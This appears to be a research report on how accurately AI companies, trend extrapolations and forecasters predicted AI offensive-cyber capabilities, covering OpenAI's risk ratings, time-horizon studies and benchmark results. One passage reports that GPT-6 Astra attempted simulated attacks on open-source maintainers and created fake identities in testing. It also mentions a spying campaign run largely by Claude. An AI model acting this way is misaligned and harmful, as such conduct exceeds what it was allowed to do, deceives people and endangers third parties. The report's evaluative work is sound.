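AI companies test their models before anyone else can, so they should have been best placed to predict these abilities. OpenAI is the easiest to grade because it has rated its main models' hacking ability on a published scale since December 2023. Its judgements about each model were mostly defensible when it made them, but they went out of date quickly. Its warnings about future models were correct, but they never included a date, and the clearest ones came less than three months before the events they predicted.

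### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, describing how it tested the model for safety. In the card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could draft phishing emails and explain some vulnerabilities, but was no better than existing tools at reconnaissance, exploiting flaws or moving through a network. Outside security experts hired by OpenAI found that GPT-4 could explain a flaw if the code was short enough to read at once, but was poor at building exploits.

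A year later, researchers outside OpenAI got much stronger results from the same model. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that GPT-4, connected to software tools, exploited 13 of 15 publicly known flaws. GPT-3.5, several open models and two standard security tools exploited none. The result suggests that a reader of the 2023 card would have underestimated what GPT-4 could do with better prompting and tools, though it doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's finding, because the agent worked from published descriptions of the flaws.

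OpenAI introduced its four risk levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and revised them in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025):

| Level | Meaning from December 2023 | Meaning from April 2025 | First model above the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps only with non-programming work such as translation, and can't carry out parts of an attack | Dropped | – |
| Medium | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed at key tasks | Dropped | Deep Research, 25 February 2025 |
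| High | Develops valuable exploits against hardened targets by itself, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026, as a precaution |
| Critical | Develops zero-day exploits across all software projects, or invents and carries out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or does the same as before | GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 |

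The early Low ratings look right. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o solved 19% of hacking puzzles at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 46%, 13% and 13% at the same levels with 12 attempts at each puzzle, and again judged that this fell short of Medium. These results fit AISI's finding that models failed most apprentice-level tasks at the time.

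On 31 January 2025, OpenAI rated its o3-mini model Low. Twenty-five days later it rated Deep Research Medium, as OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) records. That gap sounds alarming, but some model will always be the last one below a threshold, and its rating will always look short-lived. It is fairer to look at several findings and how long passed before OpenAI reported the opposite about a newer model:

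| Finding | Opposite finding | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023: GPT-4 doesn't improve on existing tools for exploiting flaws | February 2025: Deep Research advances the exploitation of real flaws enough to be Medium | 23 months |
| December 2024: o1 doesn't advance exploitation enough to be Medium | February 2025: Deep Research does | Under 3 months |
| April 2025: no OpenAI model is capable enough to pose severe cyber risks | February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex might be | Under 10 months |
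| November 2025: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is not High | February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex might be | Under 3 months |

A company that buys security software or trains staff once a year could not have relied on any of the last three findings for a full year, though each may have been accurate about the model it described.

Anthropic's findings could go out of date just as quickly. Its Firefox results for Claude Opus 4.6 were out of date once it had tested Mythos Preview.

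### Were the High and Critical ratings right?

OpenAI was unsure whether GPT-5.3-Codex deserved a High rating for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company could not rule out that it was High. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Fortune also notes that OpenAI admitted it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks.

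Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex and was less impressed. Its *Model Evaluation* found the model "materially similar" to the two OpenAI models before it, neither of which OpenAI had rated High. The model scored 86% on network tasks, 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% on evading detection. It completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, because it lost track of its reasoning or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

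The High rating probably somewhat overstated what GPT-5.3-Codex could do, but it was a well-timed precaution. Only two months later, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a practice network. A company that had waited for definitive evidence would have put its safeguards in place at about the time they became necessary, with no time to fix mistakes.

The Critical rating rests on stronger evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. By 1 September, it was sure that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working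 attacks.

Irregular's outside evaluation that month found that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two companies may have tested different targets, and there is no agreed standard for "hardened". But a strict judge relying only on outside evidence would hesitate to call Astra Critical, at least under the first half of the definition.

### Warnings without dates

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop, so that it would have time to prepare. Its public forecasts about hacking were vague:

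| Date | Warning | Time until the first High rating in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI systems will "soon" be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm | Just under 10 months |
| November 2025 | Models will cross the High threshold "in the near future" | Under 3 months |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI is planning as though each new model could reach High | 57 days |
| 23 January 2026 | Altman expects to reach High "soon" | 13 days |

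OpenAI published the November warning in the system card where it rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High. It published the December warning in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). HackerNoob.tips (2026) reported Altman's warning.

All four statements came true, but none can be given a Brier score. OpenAI's November warning, for example, said "in the near future" without giving a probability or a deadline. If that meant an 80% chance within six months, the warning would score an excellent 0.04. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had far less information, but they did give a probability that OpenAI's rating would rise to Medium by a fixed date.

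Unlike outside forecasters, OpenAI also decides when to release its models and what rating to give them, so it can partly make its own forecast come true. Altman made his statement thirteen days before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, when he was almost certainly describing a model that already existed. The statement was useful notice of an upcoming product, but it is poor evidence that he can predict AI progress.

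The scores in the December warning were more informative than the rest of it. GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's hacking puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. OpenAI attributed much of the improvement to "compaction", a method that lets a model keep working after it reaches the limit on how much text it can read at once. In 2023, OpenAI had named this limit as one of GPT-4's main weaknesses for hacking.

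OpenAI's Fouad Matin gave a similar explanation in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). He said models' growing ability to work for long periods makes brute-force attacks practical, but he thought any defended network would catch such attacks fairly easily. His point about defended networks has held up better than most statements from that year. Astra still evaded detection only about half the time in Irregular's tests, and AISI's hardest practice network had nobody watching for intruders.

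OpenAI was more specific about biology, where the evidence was clearer. In February 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats and would soon cross its High threshold for that risk. It made no such prediction about hacking. The first High rating in biology came about five months later, in July 2025, and the first in cybersecurity came almost seven months after that. OpenAI therefore got the order right, but it gave the public very little sense of how soon the cybersecurity rating would follow.

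### Did the safety policies still work when models reached the thresholds?

Setting danger thresholds in advance makes it harder for a company to redefine danger once it has a product to sell. But it also requires guessing years ahead which abilities will matter, and OpenAI called its 2023 thresholds speculative.

One of those guesses was to exclude finding vulnerabilities from the definition of Low. OpenAI reasoned that the harm comes from building and using an exploit, rather than from finding a flaw. Less than a year later, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found an exploitable flaw in widely used software. As the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out, Google used that discovery to fix the flaw, which fits OpenAI's reasoning. But finding flaws was also among the first hacking skills in which AI did something new, and under the 2023 definition OpenAI had no reason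 to raise its rating in response. The 2025 definition of High includes finding vulnerabilities when it is combined with exploiting them.

The 2025 revision also made Critical easier to reach. The old wording required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which no human team could manage either. Under that wording, Astra might have qualified only through the other route, inventing and carrying out whole attacks. Comparisons of the 2023 policy with the 2026 rating should allow for this change, which made the policy more cautious.

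There was a bigger problem with the tests. OpenAI defined Medium partly by how much time a model saves a human attacker, but the tests behind Deep Research's Medium rating were contest puzzles that the model solved by itself. The tests also became too easy:

- By August 2025, OpenAI had stopped reporting results on high-school puzzles, because they no longer gave a useful signal, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).
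- By February 2026, it reported only the professional puzzles, on which GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than the model before it.
- On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting flaws in web applications, the same two models scored 90% and 87%.

GPT-5.3-Codex clearly outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, only on OpenAI's own practice networks, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. Even this result is less reliable than it looks, because OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. An older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had solved 9, so scores had not risen steadily. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario about evading security software, and none of the scenarios had defenders who could interrupt an attack.

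OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so the tests could only rule that rating out. This is reasonable while models are weak. Once a model passes all three, the company has to rely on judgement, and the strongest claim its evidence supports is that it cannot rule out a High rating.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. To tell its best models apart, OpenAI had to build a new test and bring in experts shortly before release.

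The policy did affect OpenAI's actions. After the August announcement, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks. A separate two-week pause in some training was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, not to the rating. The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check whether a partial pause met that condition, because OpenAI wrote the standard, rated the model and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

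### Did companies have reasons to shade the truth?

A company might understate a model's hacking ability so that it can release the model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI had an incentive to do this under the 2023 framework, which allowed it to release only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards.

If OpenAI had been understating its models' hacking ability, outsiders should usually have found more ability than it reported. They did with GPT-4, although better tools are a more likely explanation than concealment. With GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, Irregular's findings were more modest than OpenAI's ratings. The most suspicious case is GPT-5.2-Codex. *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* describes it as "very capable" in cybersecurity but does not rate it High, even though it scored almost the same on two of the three tests as the model that OpenAI soon treated as High. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex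 was not consistent enough. But OpenAI had also spent months preparing safeguards for its first High model, and outsiders can't tell whether the timing of the rating depended on the model or on the safeguards being ready.

Companies are probably less tempted to understate their models' hacking abilities now, because a high rating no longer stops a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the day it first treated a model as High. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical, after concluding that its safeguards were strong enough (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). A high rating still has drawbacks for the company, such as extra monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

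Companies may also exaggerate their models' hacking ability, since a model that can break into a hardened browser sounds capable of almost anything. OpenAI advertised the 100% score on ExploitBench in its product announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Results on that test had worried the company enough to build a replacement. The December 2025 warning also promoted OpenAI's own defensive tool, Aardvark. Customers' worry benefits a company that sells protection, even if it offers some of that protection free, as OpenAI planned to do for some open-source projects.

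So far the evidence does not show that AI companies exaggerated capability much. AISI, which has no product to sell, found that Astra could take over Zero Energy, a practice network that AISI had expected to last much longer. Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview also supported Anthropic's main claim, which was about exploitation.

The companies' marketing may be more selective about how models behave than about what they can do. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted external findings that Astra had attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities, though OpenAI published those findings in the longer system card. Socket is a security vendor with its own reasons to emphasise such attacks, but the omission makes commercial sense, because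 unauthorised hacking doesn't help to sell a model the way hacking skill does.

OpenAI put its models' hacking scores in public warnings and advertisements, and Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign run largely by its own model. Some of the AI Digest respondents whose reasoning Epoch AI examined had expected companies to hide high scores. Both disclosures may have served the companies' interests, but they were more useful to outsiders than silence. Anyone who had assumed that companies would play down their models' hacking ability would have reacted too slowly.

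## Did extrapolating measured trends work better than judgement?

Extrapolation did slightly better than the median human forecaster in the one case where we can compare them directly, but both forecasts were too low. In February 2025, researchers extended past trends to forecast a best score of 66% on *Cybench* for the start of 2026. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey had forecast 62%. The actual score was 82%. Researchers have also measured how quickly AI is becoming able to complete longer hacking tasks. Their estimates of the recent pace of improvement were roughly the same, but their estimates of how long a task AI could already complete differed about tenfold.

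### From test results to a trend line

Most of these studies start from METR's time horizons, which METR estimates by fitting a logistic curve to each model's results on tasks with known human completion times. The method adapts item response theory, which exam designers invented to compare students who had answered different questions. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it, and a model's ability by its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the 50% and 80% horizons of new models on more than a hundred software tasks.

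To turn horizons into a forecast, researchers plot them against the models' release dates and fit an exponential through the best models. The exponential has only two unknowns:

H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

H₀ is the starting horizon, m is the number of months since the start, and D is the doubling time. A forecaster can therefore get the level (H₀) or the slope (D) wrong.

If the starting horizon is too short by a factor of k, every later forecast is too low by the same factor, and every predicted date is too late by D × log₂ k months, where D is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of five months, a starting horizon that is ten times too short makes every date about 17 months late. An error in the doubling time starts small and grows. A forecast that assumes a doubling time of 8 months when the true figure is 4.7 will be too low by a factor of two after one year and more than four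 after two years.

### Three measurements of hacking

In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied the method to hacking. He is a software engineer, not a security professional, and paid for the work himself as a hobby project. He tested models released between 2019 and June 2025 on 552 tasks from five sets, ranging from one-line terminal commands to the 40 contest puzzles in *Cybench*. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months.

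Peters acknowledged several weaknesses in the study. Each model had one attempt at each task, and on the contest puzzles it could use its tools only 15 or 25 times. *Cybench* was the only set with recorded human times, so he estimated most of the other times with help from AI. Few tasks took longer than ten minutes. A small model, o4-mini, scored slightly higher than larger and supposedly better ones, which he thought was probably noise. Many of the tasks had been public for years, so models may have seen the answers in training. He also caught models searching the web for published solutions several times before he restricted their internet access.

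The project led him to found Lyptus Research, a non-profit that repeated the work more carefully in 2026. The new study cost about $70,000, according to *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, a page on the charitable funding site Manifund. Ten security professionals helped calibrate the human times for 291 tasks. Clark quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*, an issue of his AI newsletter. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The best two models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, both above both trend lines.

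AISI uses its own hacking tasks and a stricter 80% horizon. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

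The recent estimates of the doubling time, 4.7 and 5.7 months, are close for studies that used different tasks, experts and success rates. The pace is similar in ordinary programming, where AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

But the slope depends a lot on where the line starts. Lyptus's researchers got doubling times of 9.8 and 5.7 months from the same results by changing the first year. A line through all the data since 2019 averages a slow period with a fast one, and anyone who extended it from 2026 would have underestimated progress. The shorter period fits recent models better, but it includes fewer models, and choosing it requires judging that the pace has really changed.

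### Why Peters's line came out ten times too low

The newest model Peters tested came out in June 2025, and the best two Lyptus tested came out eight months later, in February 2026. With a doubling time of five months, 6 minutes should have grown to 6 × 2^(8/5), or about 18 minutes. Lyptus measured 186 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex, about ten times as long.

Faster progress can explain very little of this gap. The horizon would have had to double every 1.6 months to go from 6 minutes to 186 in eight months, and neither Lyptus nor AISI found growth close to that fast. Nearly all of the gap is an error in the horizon's level, not its growth rate, and comes from the human completion times, the budgets and the choice of tasks.

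The human times are probably the largest part. Peters based his estimates on *Cybench*, where the recorded time is that of the fastest team in an international competition. In a comment on his post, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason why his horizons were so short. An unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, lists much longer times for most of the same sets:

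| Set of tasks | Human time in Peters's study | Human time in Lyptus's study |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (very short terminal commands) | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash (turning a request into a command) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' puzzles) | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF (university contests) | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
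| *Cybench* (professional contests) | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |
| CVE-Bench (real flaws in web applications) | Not used | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym (making real programs crash) | Not used | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

A horizon of 6 minutes is in the range of the beginners' puzzles, the longest of which took 10 minutes by Peters's estimate and 41 by Lyptus's. If every human time near the horizon were four times as long, the horizon would rise from 6 minutes to about 25 with no change in the models' abilities. Budgets and tasks would then have to explain the remaining factor of about two and a half.

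Both of those probably contributed. A three-hour task is hard to finish with only 25 tool uses, but Lyptus gave its models 2 million tokens per task. Lyptus also added two sets of tasks built on real software flaws, and many of its long tasks come from these sets. These tasks may be easier for models than contest puzzles that take people equally long.

This split is only a rough estimate. The studies may not have used the same tasks from each set, so the ranges are not strictly comparable, and the Lyptus ranges come from a secondhand summary. A proper answer would require testing one model repeatedly and changing one condition at a time.

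Peters's estimate of the growth rate held up much better than his estimate of the level, though this was partly luck. He estimated a doubling time of five months for the whole period since 2019, for which Lyptus later found 9.8 months. His estimate happened to be close to Lyptus's figure for the years since 2024, which is the one that matters for forecasting.

The human times may explain this too. Multiplying every time by four wouldn't change the doubling time, because every model's horizon would rise by the same factor. But Lyptus lengthened the times for the easiest tasks and shortened them for the hardest *Cybench* ones, which raises old models' horizons more than new models' and flattens the line. Peters's line, extended back to GPT-2, a model from 2019, gives a horizon of less than a tenth of a second, while Lyptus put GPT-2 at about 30 seconds.

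### A bigger budget was worth ten months of progress

Lyptus's own measured level was also too low, at least for an attacker with more money to spend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon on the same tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised its limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens. That is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at 5.7 months per doubling.

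Some of that gain may come from a second chance instead of a bigger budget. According to the unsigned summary, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. If a model's two attempts at a task were independent and β, the steepness of its logistic curve, were 1, a second attempt alone would make the 50% horizon 2.4 times as long. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks the necessary knowledge will fail both times, so the true effect is probably smaller. Whether the gain came from a second attempt or a bigger budget hardly matters to anyone worried about attackers, since attackers can try again too.

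The token budget can also distort the measured rate of progress. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, so testing every model with the same small budget understates the newest models' abilities most and makes progress look slower than it is. Lyptus's researchers drew the same conclusion from their 10-million-token result, and said they were probably still underestimating the rate of progress.

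The Last Ones, AISI's practice network, gives a rough idea of how much the level matters. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours, and the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in spring 2026. On that one task, then, AI had a 50% horizon of at least 20 hours. The dates below come from extending each line until it reaches 20 hours:

| Starting point | Horizon at the start | Doubling time | Line reaches 20 hours |
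|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 6 minutes | 5 months | August 2028 |
| Lyptus, February 2026, 2 million tokens | 3.1 hours | 5.7 months | May 2027 |
| Lyptus, February 2026, 10 million tokens | 10.5 hours | 5.7 months | July 2026 |

Peters's line has the steepest slope but is more than two years late, while the last line is only a few months late. Even with Lyptus's slow doubling time of 9.8 months, a forecaster who started from 10.5 hours would have predicted November 2026, which is closer than either of the first two lines. Over a year or so, knowing what the best current model could do with a generous budget mattered more than knowing the exact doubling time.

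The comparison is a little unfair to the two studies, because AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its practice networks, far more than either study did. One undefended network is also a poor sample of 20-hour hacking tasks. But anyone forecasting real attacks faces the same problem with token limits, since attackers choose how many tokens to use.

### Trend lines against human forecasters

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) is the best test of extrapolation against judgement. It appeared a few weeks after the AI Digest survey closed and covered three of the survey's benchmarks.

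Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores in two steps, without using time horizons. First, they predicted a model's rating on Chatbot Arena from its release date. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, and it turns these votes into an Elo rating, as in chess. The best models' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line over time. Second, they fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from the rating. Using the rating as an intermediate step let them include models that nobody had tested on every benchmark.

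Before making forecasts, the researchers tested six versions of the method by fitting each to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points for the version that used Elo ratings and 12.5 for one that predicted scores directly from dates. A version that summarised each model's results on other benchmarks had a lower error of 8.2 points, but many of the best models lacked the necessary scores.

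They made one forecast for a simple set-up with little effort at elicitation, and another for the best publicly reported set-ups. For *Cybench* in January 2026, these were 55% and 66%. The second is the one to compare with the AI Digest survey, which asked about the best score anyone would reach:

| Benchmark | Trend forecast, January 2026 | Median human forecast, end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
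| *Cybench* (hacking contests) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73, simple set-up only | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, the statistical forecast and the median human forecast were wrong in the same direction, and the statistical forecast was closer by only 4 points and 1 point respectively. The human forecast was far closer on RE-Bench, but Pimpale and colleagues had no results from well-elicited models there and warned that their statistical forecast might be too low. Three benchmarks are too few to conclude much, but they give no sign that a formal method was much better than a well-informed crowd.

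The AI Digest crowd was also better placed to forecast than most, because many respondents followed AI closely and the organisers had shared the latest score they knew of. The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey did much worse. They expected it to be about ten years before AI could find and patch a flaw. Extrapolating a trend in hacking ability might have helped them, but most of the tests needed to measure one didn't exist yet.

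Pimpale and colleagues anticipated the main reason for their error on *Cybench*. They had fitted nearly all their curves to models that improved through more training on text. OpenAI's o1 had just shown that a model could also improve by reasoning for longer, and they warned that this might make their forecasts too conservative. They also noticed that their two *Cybench* forecasts were unusually close together, probably because few people had tried hard to score well on it. On SWE-bench Verified, where many teams had competed for the top score, the forecasts were 33 points apart. So the *Cybench* forecast, like Peters's and Lyptus's, started too low because the available scores understated what existing models could do.

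The forecast's range of uncertainty was more informative than its single best guess. The best guess for when a model would reach 90% on *Cybench* was December 2026, with a 95% chance that it would happen between April 2026 and April 2029. Mythos Preview had solved every task by May 2026 at the latest. That was at or near the early end of the three-year range, most of which fell after December 2026.

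Dean's extrapolation for *AI 2027* came much closer. It also used an S-shaped curve, fitted directly to past *Cybench* scores, and predicted 80% for the end of 2025. Dean published two months after Pimpale and colleagues and was forecasting companies' internal models, so the two forecasts are not quite comparable. Still, the two extrapolations differed by 14 points, more than three times the difference between Pimpale and colleagues' forecast and the human median.

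Extrapolating a trend also takes judgement, because forecasters must choose a curve, a starting date and a set of scores. But these choices are visible, so finding and correcting a wrong one is much easier than working out what to change in a survey respondent's answer of 62%. AISI, for example, nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time within three months.

### Models above the line

Even a well-fitted trend underpredicted new models in spring 2026. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw, into a single index. The index doesn't rely on estimates of how long tasks take people, so it is a useful check on the horizon studies. The best models' scores had risen in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months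 ahead.

Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found some merit in this argument for an early version that some testers had used, but the version Anthropic gave to selected companies in April was much stronger. Many benchmarks in the first comparisons were also too easy for both models to show a difference, and the gap became clear only on newer, harder ones.

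Seven months is a large jump, but smaller than the ten months GPT-5.3-Codex gained from a larger budget. The two figures come from different scales and measure somewhat different skills, so we can't compare them exactly. Still, they suggest that an analyst could easily mistake the effect of a large test budget for a breakthrough, or miss a breakthrough because the budget was too small. Epoch AI's result is fairly safe from this problem because it draws on many benchmarks.

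At first it was unclear whether Mythos Preview was a one-off or the start of a faster trend, and AISI explicitly left the question open. Later evidence favours a faster trend. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend. Since models from two companies exceeded that trend by so much within months of each other, the old slope is probably out of date.

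There was no good trend to compare Mythos Preview with on finding flaws. Epoch AI could not find a public benchmark for discovering flaws in source code that was still hard enough to be useful, so it counted real discoveries instead. The number of serious flaws entered in the standard public catalogue for 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

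AI may not have improved as dramatically as that suggests, because spending had also risen sharply. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their own software with Mythos Preview. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. The security company Aisle claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase its model.

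Results from cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, support the sceptics. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview then found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. These improvements save human work but wouldn't show up in a count of flaws.

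### When the hard tasks run out

A time horizon is only meaningful if the model fails some of the tasks. If it solves them all, the logistic curve has no best fit, because a longer horizon always matches the results slightly better. In spring 2026, the newest models succeeded so often without a token limit that AISI could not calculate their horizons.

AISI dealt with this by limiting every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes models fail more often and keeps results comparable over time. But the resulting time horizon only covers what models can do with few tokens, and attackers can use more. Even under the limit, Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's longest tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so the test could not measure how far the model's ability extended beyond that.

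AISI's tasks became too easy far sooner than its trends implied. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching 12 hours from there would take 5.5 doublings, or about 26 months at AISI's faster rate and 44 months at its slower one. Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the tasks could measure within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacking model of its time, but that could hardly explain the whole difference.

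Longer tasks would help, but they are slow and expensive to make. Someone has to design each one and pay experts to spend days on it, and a single expert's time is a poor guide to how long others would need. AISI had few human timings even for its six longest tasks. If horizons double every five months, a test whose longest task is ten times the current horizon will stay useful for about 17 months, or less if progress speeds up.

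AISI has turned to harder practice networks instead. On the hardest, Zero Energy, AISI found that two models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This clearly shows that the newer models are better, but results from one network can't show how much better they are or how fast they are improving. Forecasts of when AI will beat the next network therefore have to rely mostly on judgement.

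## Which indicators moved first, and which moved late?

Coding tests, hacking contests and bug hunting all showed AI approaching professional skill 8 to 20 months before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step practice network. Tests of whole attacks gave only about a month's warning. The largest trial of how much AI helps human attackers came out after Mythos Preview's result and found little effect.

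| Indicator | First strong signal | Date | Lead over April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, semifinal | Systems find 22 planted flaws and one real one | August 2024 | 20 months |
| General coding | Best score on SWE-bench Verified is 55% | November 2024 | 17 months |
| Contest puzzles | GPT-4o solves 92% of a beginners' set | December 2024 | 16 months |
| Live hacking contests | Four AI agents solve 19 of 20 tasks | March 2025 | 13 months |
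| Bug bounties | An AI tool tops a US ranking of bug hunters | June 2025 | 10 months |
| AI Cyber Challenge, final | Systems find 54 of 63 planted flaws | August 2025 | 8 months |
| Reported attacks | Anthropic discloses a spying campaign run mostly by Claude | November 2025 | 5 months |
| Multi-step scenarios | A model completes 5 of 11 | March 2026 | 1 month |
| Help for novices | Agents solve every challenge from an earlier human trial | June 2026 | 2 months late |
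| Volume of attacks | The NCSC reports a marked rise | November 2026 | 7 months late |

How many months one indicator led another depends on which result counts as the signal. Someone with a stricter standard might have ignored the beginners' puzzles and waited for AISI's expert-level ones, which no model solved before April 2025. The order in which the indicators moved is more reliable than the number of months between them.

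### The early signals

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025) was easy to overlook as a sign that AI could hack, because its purpose was defence. For the semifinal, DARPA (2024) planted flaws in versions of five real programs, including the Linux kernel. Nearly 40 systems together found 22 of these flaws and patched 15. They also found a flaw in SQLite that DARPA had not planted.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, and patched 68%, up from 25%. They also found 18 real flaws, and the average cost was about $152 per task. The winning team's leader said its members had entered as "AI skeptics" (Georgia Tech, 2025).

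Live contests surprised their organisers too. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two contests from March 2025 in which AI agents competed against people. For the first, the organisers chose a difficulty at which they expected AI to solve about half of the tasks. Four of the seven agents each solved 19 of the 20 tasks, and the best finished 20th among 403 registered teams. Anthropic reports that Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes, helped by running several copies at once.

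AI agents did worse in the second contest, a week later. The first had used only puzzles that an agent could solve on its own machine, but about two-thirds of the new tasks required interacting with other machines. One agent that had solved 19 of 20 tasks in the first contest solved only 5 of 62 in the second, because its tools couldn't interact with other machines. A better-equipped agent solved 20 and came 859th out of 8,129 teams, in the top 11%.

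In June 2025 an AI tool from the start-up XBOW reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. It also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, according to Waisman's *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025). The tool had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, according to XBOW's post *The Road to Top 1*. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 as valid. Another 453 reports were duplicates, merely informative or not applicable, and most of the rest were awaiting a decision. XBOW also states in the post that companies had confirmed every submission, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

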